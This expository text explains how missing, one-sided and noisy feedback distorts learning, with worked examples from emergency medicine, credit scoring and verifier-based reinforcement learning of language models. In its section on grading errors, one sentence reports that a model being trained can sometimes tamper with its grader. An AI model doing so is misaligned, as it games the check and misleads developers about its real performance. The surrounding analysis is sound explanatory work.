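# Learning from missing, one-sided and noisy feedback

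## How a learner can miss its own errors

A spam filter sorts incoming mail into an inbox and a junk folder, and it improves when users correct it. Suppose it sends a genuine job offer to junk. Few people read their junk folder closely, so nobody marks the message as genuine and the filter gets no correction. If an advertisement reaches the inbox, however, the user sees it and reports it, and the filter adjusts. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, use spam filtering as an example of a learner that receives feedback after only one of its two possible decisions. Over time, such a filter can get better at catching advertisements while still sending job offers to junk.

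In machine learning, feedback is whatever a learner receives about how good its output was, such as a label, an outcome, a rating or a reward. A learner corrects only the errors that its feedback reveals. Statisticians have had a theory of missing data since the 1970s, and since 2000 computer scientists have analysed the problem of a spam filter that seldom receives feedback on the messages it blocks. Similar gaps in feedback occur in lending, bail, policing and medicine, and in the training of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

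### Five steps from decision to correction

Five steps lead from an error to its correction. The learner makes a decision about a case. An outcome follows. A person or an instrument records the outcome. A person or a program turns the record into a label or a grade. Finally, a training procedure uses the label or grade to update the learner. The error happens at the first step, and evidence of it can be lost at any of the other four.

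Sometimes a decision prevents the outcome that would show whether it was right. A judge who jails a defendant until trial never sees whether that person would have come back to court. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes bail decisions as censoring the outcomes that courts want risk-assessment tools to predict. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) gives a milder example. A university finds out whether a student gets good grades only if it admits the student, so it never learns when it has wrongly rejected someone who would have excelled.

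The spam case differs because the outcome exists but goes unrecorded. The job offer is genuine whether or not anybody looks in the junk folder. Similarly, a patient whom doctors send home without a test may have a blocked artery that never appears in the hospital's database. These losses are easier to repair. Opening the junk folder would reveal the job offer, but there is no way to look up what a detained defendant would have done if released.

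A record can also reach the learner with the wrong content. The label may measure something other than the quantity of interest, as when a developer treats a database of who received treatment as a record of who was ill. The grader may also make a mistake. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that a program that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" when the answer key says "1/2", even though the two are equal. They identify four sources of grading error: the answer key can be wrong, the software can misread which part of a response is the answer, the comparison can fail, and in some set-ups the model being trained can tamper with the grader.

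A learner may not change even when its errors are graded correctly. The training procedure can discard a grade before using it, or the grade can cancel out in the calculation. In one common method, described later in this section, a language model attempts the same problem several times and the procedure compares the attempts' scores. If every attempt fails, the scores are all the same, the differences between them are zero, and the model does not change.

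### Notation, and why outcomes go missing

A case $x$ is everything the learner has as input about an applicant, a patient or a question. The decision is $a$, and the true outcome is $y$. If the decision prevents the outcome, $y$ is what would have happened otherwise. The indicator $O$ is 1 if somebody observes $y$ and 0 otherwise. The recorded label is $\tilde y$, and the reward $r$ is a number that grades a response. In a perfect record, $O=1$ and $\tilde y = y$ for every case. Data have selective labels when they include the true outcome only for cases that received a particular decision.

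The harm from missing data depends on why the data are missing. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, set out conditions under which an analyst can ignore the process that removed the data. Statisticians now sort missing data into three kinds, which the textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates with a weighing scale.

- Outcomes are missing completely at random when every case has the same chance of observation: $P(O=1\mid x,y)=c$ for some constant $c$. The scale's batteries ran out.
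- They are missing at random given $x$ when the chance depends on $x$ but, once $x$ is fixed, not on the outcome: $P(O=1\mid x,y)=P(O=1\mid x)$. The scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and somebody noted the surface each time.
- They are missing not at random when the chance still depends on $y$ among cases with the same $x$. The scale fails more often under heavy objects.

The name "missing at random" misleads many newcomers, because the condition allows the gaps to depend strongly on $x$. Specialists have also used the term inconsistently. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that Rubin's definition concerned only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, while most later authors required the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. The version above is a statement about variables, and it is the one that matters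 for a learner that will meet new cases.

A hypothetical emergency department with 1,000 patients illustrates the difference. Here $x$ is whether a patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, is normal or abnormal, and $y$ is whether the patient has a blocked artery. Only an invasive test can establish $y$. Of the 800 patients with a normal ECG, 40 (5%) have a blocked artery. Of the 200 with an abnormal ECG, 80 (40%) do. The true rate of blocked arteries is therefore 120 in 1,000, or 12%. The table compares three ways of choosing whom to test.

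| How doctors choose whom to test | Blocked / tested, normal ECG | Blocked / tested, abnormal ECG | Rate among the tested | Rate after reweighting by ECG | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for every patient (completely at random) | 20 / 400 | 40 / 100 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| ECG alone: 10% of normal, 90% of abnormal (at random given $x$) | 4 / 80 | 72 / 180 | 29% | 12% | 12% |
| ECG plus symptoms that nobody enters in the database (not at random) | 20 / 80 | 72 / 180 | 35% | 28% | 12% |

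Reweighting multiplies the rate within each ECG group by that group's share of all patients and adds the results. When doctors go by the ECG alone, this gives $0.8\times 5\% + 0.2\times 40\% = 12\%$, which is the true rate. When they also go by symptoms, it gives $0.8\times 25\% + 0.2\times 40\% = 28\%$, more than twice the true rate.

The data in that last row are worse because the doctors were better at choosing whom to test. They tested as many patients from each group as in the row above, but found half of the blocked arteries behind normal tracings. An analyst with only the database cannot tell which of the two rows describes her hospital, even with more records of the same sort, because the patients who would settle the question have no result. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) makes the general point that selective labels leave a model's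 average loss over the whole population undetermined unless the analyst adds an assumption.

### Kinds of feedback

The three kinds of missingness describe a dataset. A second vocabulary describes what a learner receives case by case, as it works.

With full feedback, the learner receives $y$ after every case, whatever it decided. With bandit feedback, it receives only the result of the action it chose. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because a gambler sees the payout of the machine she played but not what the others would have paid. When there are only two possible labels and the feedback is "right" or "wrong", bandit feedback is as informative as full feedback, since a wrong guess reveals the right label. It is less informative when there are many possible actions, as there are for a program that writes sentences.

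One-sided feedback arrives after one kind of decision (accept) but never after the other (reject). Computer scientists call this apple tasting, because a taster can find out whether an apple is rotten only by biting into it. In the formal model of *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), a learner that predicts 0 (reject) records a star in its history instead of the label.

One-sided feedback leads to more mistakes when the learner needs information about items it would reject. Suppose a learner knows that exactly one item in an endless catalogue is good, and the same item may appear many times. With full feedback, it can reject everything until the good item appears, make one mistake and never repeat it. With one-sided feedback, a learner that rejects everything gets no sign that it has rejected the good item and can make the same mistake every time that item appears, so it has to accept some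 items that look bad. Raman and colleagues prove that the best achievable expected number of mistakes in the worst case then grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of items that appear. If exactly one item is bad instead, the learner can accept everything until it makes one mistake, then reject that item afterwards.

Exploration means choosing an option that looks worse in order to learn its true value. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) gives a simple example. It trains a classifier to predict when a rule of thumb will disagree with the truth, but the classifier sees the truth only after it predicts "disagree". The system therefore also checks a random selection of the cases it marked "agree".

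Feedback that does arrive can also be wrong. Label bias is a systematic gap between the recorded label and the quantity it is meant to stand for. It can exist even when every label is recorded correctly, because the fault lies in the choice of what to measure. Some papers, including *Don't Throw it Away!*, reserve the term for labels that vary with a sensitive attribute of the person. A random error is a labelling or grading mistake that depends on nothing about the case except its true class, as when a grader fails one right answer in ten regardless of what the answer looks like. A systematic error depends on some other property of the case or the response, as when the grader fails right answers that contain a fraction. Either kind can be a false positive, where the grader accepts a wrong answer, or a false negative, where it rejects a right one.

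Gupta and Joshi take the division into random and systematic errors from a controlled study by Egashira and colleagues. They explain that the division matters for training because a model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, for example by writing or not writing fractions, but has no control over random ones.

### How training turns feedback into behaviour

In supervised learning, the learner gets a fixed set of cases with labels. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters $\theta$, until its predictions $f_\theta(x)$ match the labels as closely as possible. In symbols, it minimises

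$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,O_i=1}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\tilde y_i\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of observed cases and the loss $\ell$ is a penalty for each mismatch. Cases with $O=0$ are absent from the sum, and so is the true outcome $y$, except in so far as $\tilde y$ agrees with it. For a yes-or-no label and a standard loss, a flexible enough model with plenty of data will approach $P(\tilde y=1\mid x, O=1)$, the rate of positive labels among similar cases that somebody observed. Its users usually want $P(y=1\mid x)$. For a normal ECG in the last row of the table, the model would give 25% where the answer is 5%.

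In reinforcement learning, the learner acts, receives a reward, and shifts towards actions that received higher rewards, without a fixed set of right answers. It chooses actions using a policy, $\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ in situation $x$. For a language model, $x$ is the prompt and $a$ is the whole response, and one complete attempt during training is called a rollout. The reward is a form of bandit feedback because it covers only the response the model produced. The policy therefore shapes its own training data, and training does not directly make a good answer more likely if the model never writes it.

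Training of this kind commonly uses a policy-gradient method. The procedure samples a response and checks whether its reward was higher or lower than one would expect for that prompt. It then makes the response more probable if the reward was higher and less probable if it was lower, in proportion to the difference:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid x), \qquad A = r - b.$$

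The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid x)$ is the direction in which a small change in the parameters raises the log-probability of the response fastest. Here $\eta$ is the step size, $b$ is a baseline (the expected reward), and $A$ is the advantage. The formula does not include the true quality of the response, so a mistaken reward changes the parameters as much as a correct reward of the same value.

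In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program or model called a verifier decides whether a response earns a reward. The verifier might compare the final answer with an answer key, or run generated code against tests. Gupta and Joshi trace the term RLVR to a training recipe called Tülu 3, and its popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Whether the verifier has made a mistake depends on what the designer wanted. If the aim is sound reasoning, rewarding a correct final answer reached through a faulty argument is a false positive.

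RLVR also needs a baseline. As *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, an older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate it, while Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average. With $G$ responses and rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the group-relative advantage of response $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

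$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The full GRPO objective, given in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), also limits the incentive to move the policy far in one update and penalises drift from a reference model.

If two of eight responses to a maths problem are right and the verifier marks them all correctly, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the verifier mistakenly accepts one of the wrong answers, the mean rises to 0.375 and all three accepted answers get about +1.29. The update now reinforces that wrong answer, which it would otherwise have discouraged, as strongly as it reinforces the right ones,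 and the right answers' advantage is a quarter smaller. If all eight responses are wrong and the verifier correctly rejects them, every advantage is zero. This is the loss at the update step described earlier, and according to Gupta and Joshi such groups are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes. Some training recipes filter them out.

### Why a held-out test set shares the defect

Developers normally check a model on a held-out test set, which consists of records set aside before training. This helps detect memorisation, because a model that has only stored its training cases will do badly on new ones. It does not help detect lost errors, because a random split leaves the same gaps and the same mislabelling in both parts. The rejected applicant, for example, is missing from both. The test score therefore estimates the average loss against $\tilde y$ among cases with $O=1$, the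 same quantity that training minimised. If a verifier passes empty answers during training and the developer also uses it for the test, empty answers count as successes there too.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, show how much a model's performance can differ between tested and untested patients. They took three existing ECG models and trained them further on emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries, to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterised patients. Among untested patients they scored 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing,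 which a test set of only catheterised patients would not have revealed.

Part of the drop could come from a change of outcome. Untested patients have no diagnosis on record, so the researchers used major adverse cardiac events within 30 days as a stand-in. But other models in the same study, trained on heart-attack diagnoses in a Chinese cohort, scored 0.680 to 0.709 on the same untested patients with the same stand-in, so an ECG can evidently predict these events. A model trained on diagnoses of unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal, scored 0.310.

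Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to the way doctors choose whom to test. The same reversal can occur in the invented emergency department. Suppose its doctors had tested only 10 of the healthy patients with a normal ECG, instead of 60. The record would then show blocked arteries in 20 of the 30 tested patients with a normal ECG (67%), against 40% of those with an abnormal one. A model fitted to that record would rank a normal ECG as more dangerous than an abnormal one. Among the untested patients, the abnormal ECG is more dangerous, with blocked arteries in 8 of 20 patients, against 20 of 770 with a normal ECG. This account fits less well with the finding that a type of heart attack that can also leave the ECG normal was among the diagnoses that carried over well.

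The researchers also ran a simulation in which they calculated each risk among tested patients exactly, so small samples and poor fitting could not affect the results. With testing strongly targeted and 70% of the disease undetectable from the model's input, the AUC among untested patients was 0.38. Reweighting using only the model's input did not prevent the reversal. Reweighting by the true probability of a test, which depended on clinical signs missing from that input, restored a better-than-chance ranking. A hospital will seldom know that probability, because it depends on things a doctor noticed but did not write down.

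## Lenders that learn only from the applicants they accept

Unlike the hospital in the last example, a lender that decides by computer can have a full record of the reasons for its decisions. Its scoring model, or scorecard, predicts each applicant's probability of default, and the lender accepts everyone below a cutoff. If no employee overrides the score and the lender keeps every application, the outcomes are missing at random given $x$, in the terms of the previous section.

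A lender with a strict cutoff sees no outcomes for whole classes of applicants, whereas the hospital tested some patients with each kind of ECG. The lender also trains its next model on the loans it made under the present one, so when it wrongly rejects applicants, it doesn't collect the evidence that would have corrected the mistake later.

### The hot stove effect

The hot stove effect is named after a cat that Mark Twain described in 1897, which sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids all stove lids, including cold ones. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) described the effect in people and organisations. A learner that overestimates an option tries it again, and the new results lower the estimate, but a learner that underestimates the option avoids it and gets no new results to correct the estimate. Across many learners, the average estimate ends up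 too low.

Suppose that 80% of the people in some group repay their loans, and that many lenders each try the group with ten loans. A lender carries on if at least eight borrowers repay, and otherwise stops lending to the group for good. If $X$ is the number who repay, the share of lenders that stop is

$$P(X\le 7)=1-\sum_{j=8}^{10}\binom{10}{j}\,0.8^{j}\,0.2^{10-j}\approx 0.32.$$

The 32% of lenders who stop have seen 6.5 repayments on average, so they believe the group repays 65% of its loans. The 68% who carry on have seen 8.7 on average, so they believe it repays 87%. At this point the mean belief is still exactly 80%, because the errors balance. The lenders who carry on then make hundreds more loans and their belief falls to 80%, while those who stopped still believe 65%. The mean settles at $0.32\times 65\%+0.68\times 80\%\approx 75\%$.

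All of these lenders counted correctly, and each one that stopped has a real record of bad loans. The bias depends heavily on the size of the first trial. If each lender makes only five loans and stops when fewer than four borrowers repay, the mean belief settles at about 73%. If each makes 100 loans and stops when fewer than 80 repay, it settles at about 78%. Groups that lenders have seldom served therefore suffer most, which agrees with Denrell and March's conclusion that learning from experience works against novel and risky options.

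Denrell and March also found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, because the learner gives up less readily. But the learner also persists longer with options that really are poor. A lender that makes 100 loans to each group before judging it will make 100 loans even to a group in which half the borrowers default.

Real lenders often cut back after bad results instead of withdrawing altogether. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains when they only cut back. In his model, a learner takes a first sample, then a second whose size depends on the first average, and finally averages the data from both. If a higher first average always leads to a larger second sample, the expected final average is below the true mean, whatever the distribution of outcomes. If the learner instead collects more data after a low first average,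 the expected final average is too high.

In his numerical example, outcomes have a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two draws, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The final average has an expected value of −0.141, and about 59% of learners end below zero, because a negative first average is followed by fewer draws and so keeps more weight. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6 after ten more draws, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3 after one more.

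The loan example behaves the same way. Suppose the encouraged lenders make 90 more loans and the disappointed ones make ten more. The disappointed lenders' belief rises from 65% to 72.5% on average, and the mean belief across all lenders is about 78%. The error is smaller than before and can keep shrinking, because a lender that makes even a few loans a year to the group will eventually get close to the truth.

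Denrell considered Bayesian learners, who start from a correct prior distribution over how good options are and give small samples less weight. Their beliefs are right on average across options, but more than half of the learners still end up below the prior mean if the prior and the outcomes are both normally distributed and better beliefs lead to larger samples. A minority end up well above it, which balances out the low beliefs. The review chapter *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) applies the same logic to risk aversion and to mistrust, since a person who avoids dealing with people gets little evidence that other people are trustworthy.

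### Apple tasting

Apple tasting is the formal model of one-sided feedback, and it can be used to count the mistakes that a learner in this position must make. In each of $T$ rounds, a case arrives, such as a loan application, and the learner sees the true label only if it accepts the case. Accepting a bad case or rejecting a good one counts as one mistake, even though the learner never finds out about its wrong rejections. An opponent may choose the hardest possible cases, so the results hold in the worst case. The learner starts with a class of candidate rules, one of which may be right.

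David Helmbold, Nicholas Littlestone and Philip Long, who first analysed the model, found a way to convert a learner designed for full feedback into one that can cope with one-sided feedback. The converted learner overrules a small random share $p$ of its own rejections. Suppose that some rule in the class is always right, and that with full feedback the original learner would make at most $M_+$ wrong acceptances and $M_-$ wrong rejections. Overruling adds at most $pT$ wrong acceptances. Whenever the learner's current rule would reject a good case, there is a chance $p$ that the learner accepts it anyway and discovers the fault. It therefore makes fewer than $1/p$ such mistakes, on average, before each of its $M_-$ corrections. The expected total is at most

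$$M_+ + pT + \frac{M_-}{p},$$

which is smallest at $p=\sqrt{M_-/T}$, where it equals $M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}$, the bound that Raman and colleagues restate. For 10,000 applicants and a learner that would need four corrections, the best share is 2%. The bound then allows 200 mistakes from exploring and 200 from good applicants rejected while a fault lasts. With full feedback the same learner would wrongly reject only four.

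Raman and colleagues then showed that, when some rule in the class is always right, the worst-case number of mistakes can grow in only three ways. For some classes, including every finite one, it levels off at a constant, which may be large. For others it grows like $\sqrt{T}$, as it does for the catalogue with one good item in the previous section. For the rest it grows in proportion to $T$, so the learner never improves. The $\sqrt{T}$ case does not occur with full feedback.

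Loans do not fit that assumption, because two applicants with identical files may behave differently and no rule is always right. Theorists then measure regret, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule in the class. Let $L$ be the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case with full feedback and perfect labels. Raman and colleagues proved that with one-sided feedback and noisy labels the best achievable regret lies between

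$$\sqrt{LT/8}\quad\text{and}\quad 3\sqrt{LT\ln T}.$$

For $L=4$ and $T=10{,}000$, that is between 71 and about 1,820 extra mistakes. The lower bound applies even with full feedback, so noise slows learning whether or not the lender sees every outcome. One-sided feedback increases the number of extra mistakes by at most a constant factor times a slowly growing logarithmic one. This is encouraging for lenders, provided they use a learner that explores.

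Chase and Mehalel (2025) proved in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* that every class learnable with full feedback is also learnable with one-sided feedback by a learner that makes no random choices. In the simplest case, such a learner explores by accepting a type of item after rejecting it about $\sqrt{T}$ times. Avoiding randomness adds few mistakes when some rule is perfect but can add many when labels are noisy. For any class of the middle kind, if the best rule makes about $\sqrt{T}$ mistakes, the best random learner's mistakes grow roughly like $\sqrt{T}$ and the best deterministic learner's grow roughly like $T^{3/4}$.

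Choosing the order of the cases helps only sometimes. A company with many job applications can decide whom to interview first, and *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* shows that for some classes this reduces the number of mistakes to at most the order of $\log n$ for $n$ candidates. With noisy labels, the number of mistakes stays near $\sqrt{n}$ for every learnable class, even when the company chooses the order.

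These results are for a game that counts both kinds of mistake equally and reveals the label immediately. But a lender loses far more from a default than from a missed customer, and a borrower may take months to default.

### Retraining on accepted applicants

A lender that does no exploring refits its model to all the loans it has made so far and applies the new model to the next applicants. Computer scientists call this a greedy learner. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) proves that a greedy learner can fail permanently, even when its model has the right mathematical form and starts from a random sample of applicants.

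In their example, one applicant in ten belongs to a group whose features have nothing in common with anybody else's, so data about other applicants provides no information about the group. The group's true value to the lender is slightly above the cutoff $c$. The initial sample contains $n'$ members of the group, and each outcome includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A linear model estimates the group's value as the average of those $n'$ outcomes, so the standard error is $1/\sqrt{n'}$. If the true value is one standard error above the cutoff, the estimate has a 16% chance of falling below it. If that happens, the lender rejects the whole group, sees no more outcomes from it and never revises the estimate, which is the hot stove effect in a regression model. The loss grows with every later applicant from the group.

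The smaller example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) needs no noise. Every applicant repays. Each has a single feature $x$, which is −1 for 90% of them and +1 for the other 10%. The model has one parameter $\theta$, between 0 and a maximum $B$. It predicts repayment with probability $\sigma(\theta x)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the lender accepts whenever $\theta x\ge 0$.

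With outcomes for everybody, the average loss is

$$0.9\log(1+e^{\theta})+0.1\log(1+e^{-\theta}),$$

which is smallest at $\theta=0$. At that value the lender accepts everyone. If it starts with any $\theta$ above 0, however, it accepts only the 10% with $x=+1$. All of them repay, so the loss on the observed loans is $\log(1+e^{-\theta})$, which falls as $\theta$ rises. Retraining therefore pushes $\theta$ to its maximum. With $B=5$, the model gives accepted applicants a 99.3% chance of repaying and rejected ones a 0.7% chance. The lender rejects 90% of its applicants, all of whom would have repaid, while its own records show no defaults and almost perfect predictions.

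The example relies on an unusually rigid model. A scorecard with an ordinary constant term could predict that everyone repays, whereas this one predicts a 50% chance for everybody even at its best setting. A lender that starts at exactly $\theta=0$ also stays there. The example proves that retraining can go as wrong as the parameter's range allows, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The failure Jiang and colleagues describe is easier to imagine in practice, because it needs only a small group, a noisy first sample and a value near the cutoff.

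Valdrighi and colleagues propose training against a pessimistic guess about the missing outcomes. The lender supplies lower and upper limits, $l$ and $u$, on each rejected applicant's probability of repayment, and the procedure replaces the unknown loss with an upper bound calculated from those limits. They prove that each update differs from the one full information would give by at most an amount that shrinks as $l$ and $u$ get closer together.

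In the paper's example, the method works only if the lender knows something about the people it rejects. With the uninformative limits 0 and 1, the pessimistic loss is smallest at $\theta\approx 0.105$, so the model is much less confident but the lender still rejects the 90%. If the lender can rule out a repayment rate below about 11% among the rejected, the minimum moves to $\theta=0$ and the lender accepts everyone. It could learn this from older loans, made when the cutoff was lower, if repayment behaviour has not changed much since.

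### Loans that a lender approved at random

Measuring how large these effects are in real lending requires outcomes for people whom a lender would normally reject, and few lenders have them. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses such data from Monedo, a financial technology company that made small loans in Spain. Of 59,593 applications, Monedo accepted 39,579 by its usual process, approved another 1,967 at random and rejected the other 18,047. A loan counted as bad if the customer fell behind for at least three months in a row. Among loans approved by the usual process, 39% were bad, compared with 66% of those approved at random.

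The random sample also allows an estimate of the bad rate among the applicants Monedo rejected. Monedo had historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If the random and the ordinary loans came from the same population of applicants, a bad rate of 66% overall and 39% among the accepted implies a rate of roughly 73% to 84% among the rejected. The scorecard evidently helped to identify bad risks, but roughly 16% to 27% of the people it excluded would have repaid.

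The researchers used the random loans only for testing. They trained scorecards on Monedo's ordinary data, then compared how well the scorecards seemed to perform on accepted applicants with how well they performed on the random sample. Estimates of the AUC from accepted applicants alone were typically off by 0.123, about a quarter of the distance between guessing and a perfect score. The gap was wider in a simulation of a lender going through 500 rounds of accepting applicants and retraining. Judged on accepted applicants, the scorecard seemed to admit about 1.4% bad loans, but the figure was about 21% when the researchers applied it to new applicants.

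A lender that uses such estimates to choose between models may do little better than choosing at random. In an earlier paper, *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, the same group (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019) ranked scorecards with different settings by AUC on accepted applicants and again on an unbiased sample. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.0132. The scorecards were all versions of one type of model, so their true performance may have differed little, which would weaken the correlation even without bias. The result is still a reason not to tune a scorecard on accepted applicants.

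To correct the evaluation, Kozodoi and colleagues put the rejected applicants back into the test set with provisional outcomes. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Take each rejected applicant's score from a current or earlier scorecard as a probability of default.
2. Draw an outcome for each of them at random, using that probability.
3. Calculate the new scorecard's performance on the accepted and rejected applicants together.
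4. Repeat with fresh draws until the average performance stops changing.

This Bayesian evaluation cut the typical error in the AUC from 0.123 to 0.011, and the error in the rate of bad loans a lender would accept from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. Reweighting the accepted applicants to resemble the whole population was about as inaccurate as ignoring the rejected ones, with errors of 0.128 and 3.2 points.

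Scores from a biased model can correct a bias because the method requires only a rough estimate of how many rejected applicants would default and of what kind, not which ones. An old scorecard gives some indication of both. In simulations, the method still did better than an evaluation on accepted applicants after the researchers had badly corrupted the scores, but its estimates became less accurate. A lender without a random sample cannot tell how good its old scores are for people it has never lent to.

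### Guessing the missing outcomes

Lenders have also long tried to repair the training data by assigning outcomes to rejected applicants, a practice called reject inference. Specialists have long doubted it, and David Hand and William Henley titled a 1993 paper "Can reject inference ever work?" The obvious objection is that a model trained on accepted applicants can only guess whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and training on those guesses adds no new observations of repayment.

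Kozodoi and colleagues tested several versions on the random loans. The crudest labels every rejected applicant as a defaulter. Another uses scores from a credit bureau, a company that collects borrowers' records from many lenders. Hard cutoff augmentation trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to score the rejected ones and labels each as good or bad according to a threshold. Parcelling groups the rejected applicants into bands by score and assigns labels at random within each band, in proportion to an assumed default rate. The lender can set this rate higher than the rate among accepted applicants with similar scores.

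They also tested reweighting and a Heckman model, neither of which adds guessed labels. The Heckman model estimates the acceptance decision and the outcome together to account for unrecorded factors that affect both.

Their own method, bias-aware self-learning, is more selective about which rejected applicants it labels. It first discards those who differ most from the accepted applicants, because a model trained on the accepted is less reliable for them, and those who are most similar, because they add little information. A logistic regression then labels only the applicants for whom its predictions are most confident, assigning more bad labels than good ones. A more powerful model trains on the enlarged data. The cycle repeats until Bayesian evaluation shows no further improvement.

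The table gives the results on the random loans. The last column is the average rate of bad loans when the lender accepts the 20% to 40% of applicants whom the scorecard ranks as safest.

| Treatment of rejected applicants in training | AUC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label by credit bureau score | 0.798 | 25.1% |
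| Hard cutoff augmentation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Heckman model (two-step version) | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labelling every rejected applicant as a defaulter made results much worse, as one would expect if a sixth or more of those labels were wrong. Parcelling, the Heckman model and reweighting all performed within half a percentage point of doing nothing. Only the selective method made a clear difference, and it prevented fewer than two bad loans in every hundred. Most of its advantage came from the filtering step, which leaves unlabelled the applicants who differ most from past borrowers. The lender knows least about these applicants, so the method does not fill the largest gap in the lender's knowledge.

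The researchers knew every outcome in the simulation, so they could compare the selective method with a scorecard trained on all the outcomes. Missing outcomes raised the rate of bad loans by about six percentage points, and the method reduced that increase by about a quarter. The method helped most when the lender accepted few applicants and when good and bad borrowers were easy to tell apart.

Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that correcting the evaluation is worth more than correcting the training. Better training raised the expected return per dollar lent by up to 2.07 percentage points. Using the corrected evaluation to choose what share of applicants to accept raised it by up to 5.67 points. These figures use loan terms from US statistics, not Monedo's accounts, and they do not fully agree with the paper's estimate in dollars, a gain of \$29.27 on an average loan of \$375, or nearly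 8%. It is still plausible that correcting the evaluation is worth more, since a lender that badly misjudges its default rate can accept far too many applicants however well it ranks them.

### What each remedy costs and assumes

Reweighting uses only data that the lender already has. It assumes that the recorded features account for every acceptance, and that each kind of applicant had some chance of acceptance. An automated lender may satisfy the first condition but violates the second, because it never accepts applicants on the wrong side of its cutoff. If applicants of one kind have a one-in-ten chance of acceptance, each accepted applicant can be weighted to count as ten, but if none are accepted, there is no one to weight. This helps to explain why reweighting achieved so little at Monedo, whose approval process was fully automated.

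The first condition fails when staff overrule the scorecard using information it does not include. A loan officer might, for example, reject an applicant over an unrecorded court judgment. The Heckman model is designed for that situation, but it assumes that the unrecorded factors follow a particular distribution, usually a normal one. In the simulations of Kozodoi and colleagues, it did better than bias-aware self-learning once more than about 20% of the scorecard's decisions had been overridden because of hidden information, but it did very badly when there were few overrides. A lender cannot tell from its loan data alone which situation it is in, although it may know how often its staff overrule the score.

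Reject inference costs little money, but it assumes that patterns among accepted applicants also hold among rejected ones. Valdrighi and colleagues' pessimistic training makes a weaker assumption, that the rejected applicants' repayment rate falls within a plausible range, but it gives vaguer answers when that range is wide. Both methods, like Bayesian evaluation, require the lender to keep rejected applicants' files, which Kozodoi and colleagues acknowledge is a privacy problem.

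Exploration needs the fewest assumptions because it collects the missing outcomes instead of guessing them, but the lender incurs more defaults. Monedo's 1,967 random loans produced about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary ones would have. A smaller programme could still be informative. If a lender with 18,047 rejected applicants had accepted one in 50 of them at random, the roughly 360 extra loans would have been enough to estimate the default rate of the whole rejected group with a standard error of about two percentage points. About 260 to 300 of those loans would have defaulted, harming the borrowers as well as the lender.

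The lender can reduce the cost by choosing whom to explore. Jiang and colleagues propose accepting an applicant whenever

$$\hat\mu(x)+\rho\sqrt{x^\top A^{-1}x}>c,$$

where $\hat\mu(x)$ is the model's estimate of the applicant's value, $A$ summarises the features of everyone accepted so far and $\rho$ sets the amount of exploration. The square root measures how uncertain the estimate is. For a separate group with $n$ past borrowers it equals $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a group with four gets five times the bonus of a group with 100. The bonus shrinks as outcomes come in, and the lender stops accepting the group if it really is below the cutoff. In the earlier example of a group that the greedy learner rejected forever, the bonus would lead the lender to try the group again.

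Under their assumptions about the model and the noise, this rule is guaranteed to bring the average loss per round down to $\epsilon$ within a number of rounds that grows like $1/\epsilon^2$. The bound for a lender that accepts everyone for an initial period and then freezes its model grows like $1/\epsilon^3$. Halving the target loss therefore multiplies the bound by about four with continuous exploration and by about eight with the initial period.

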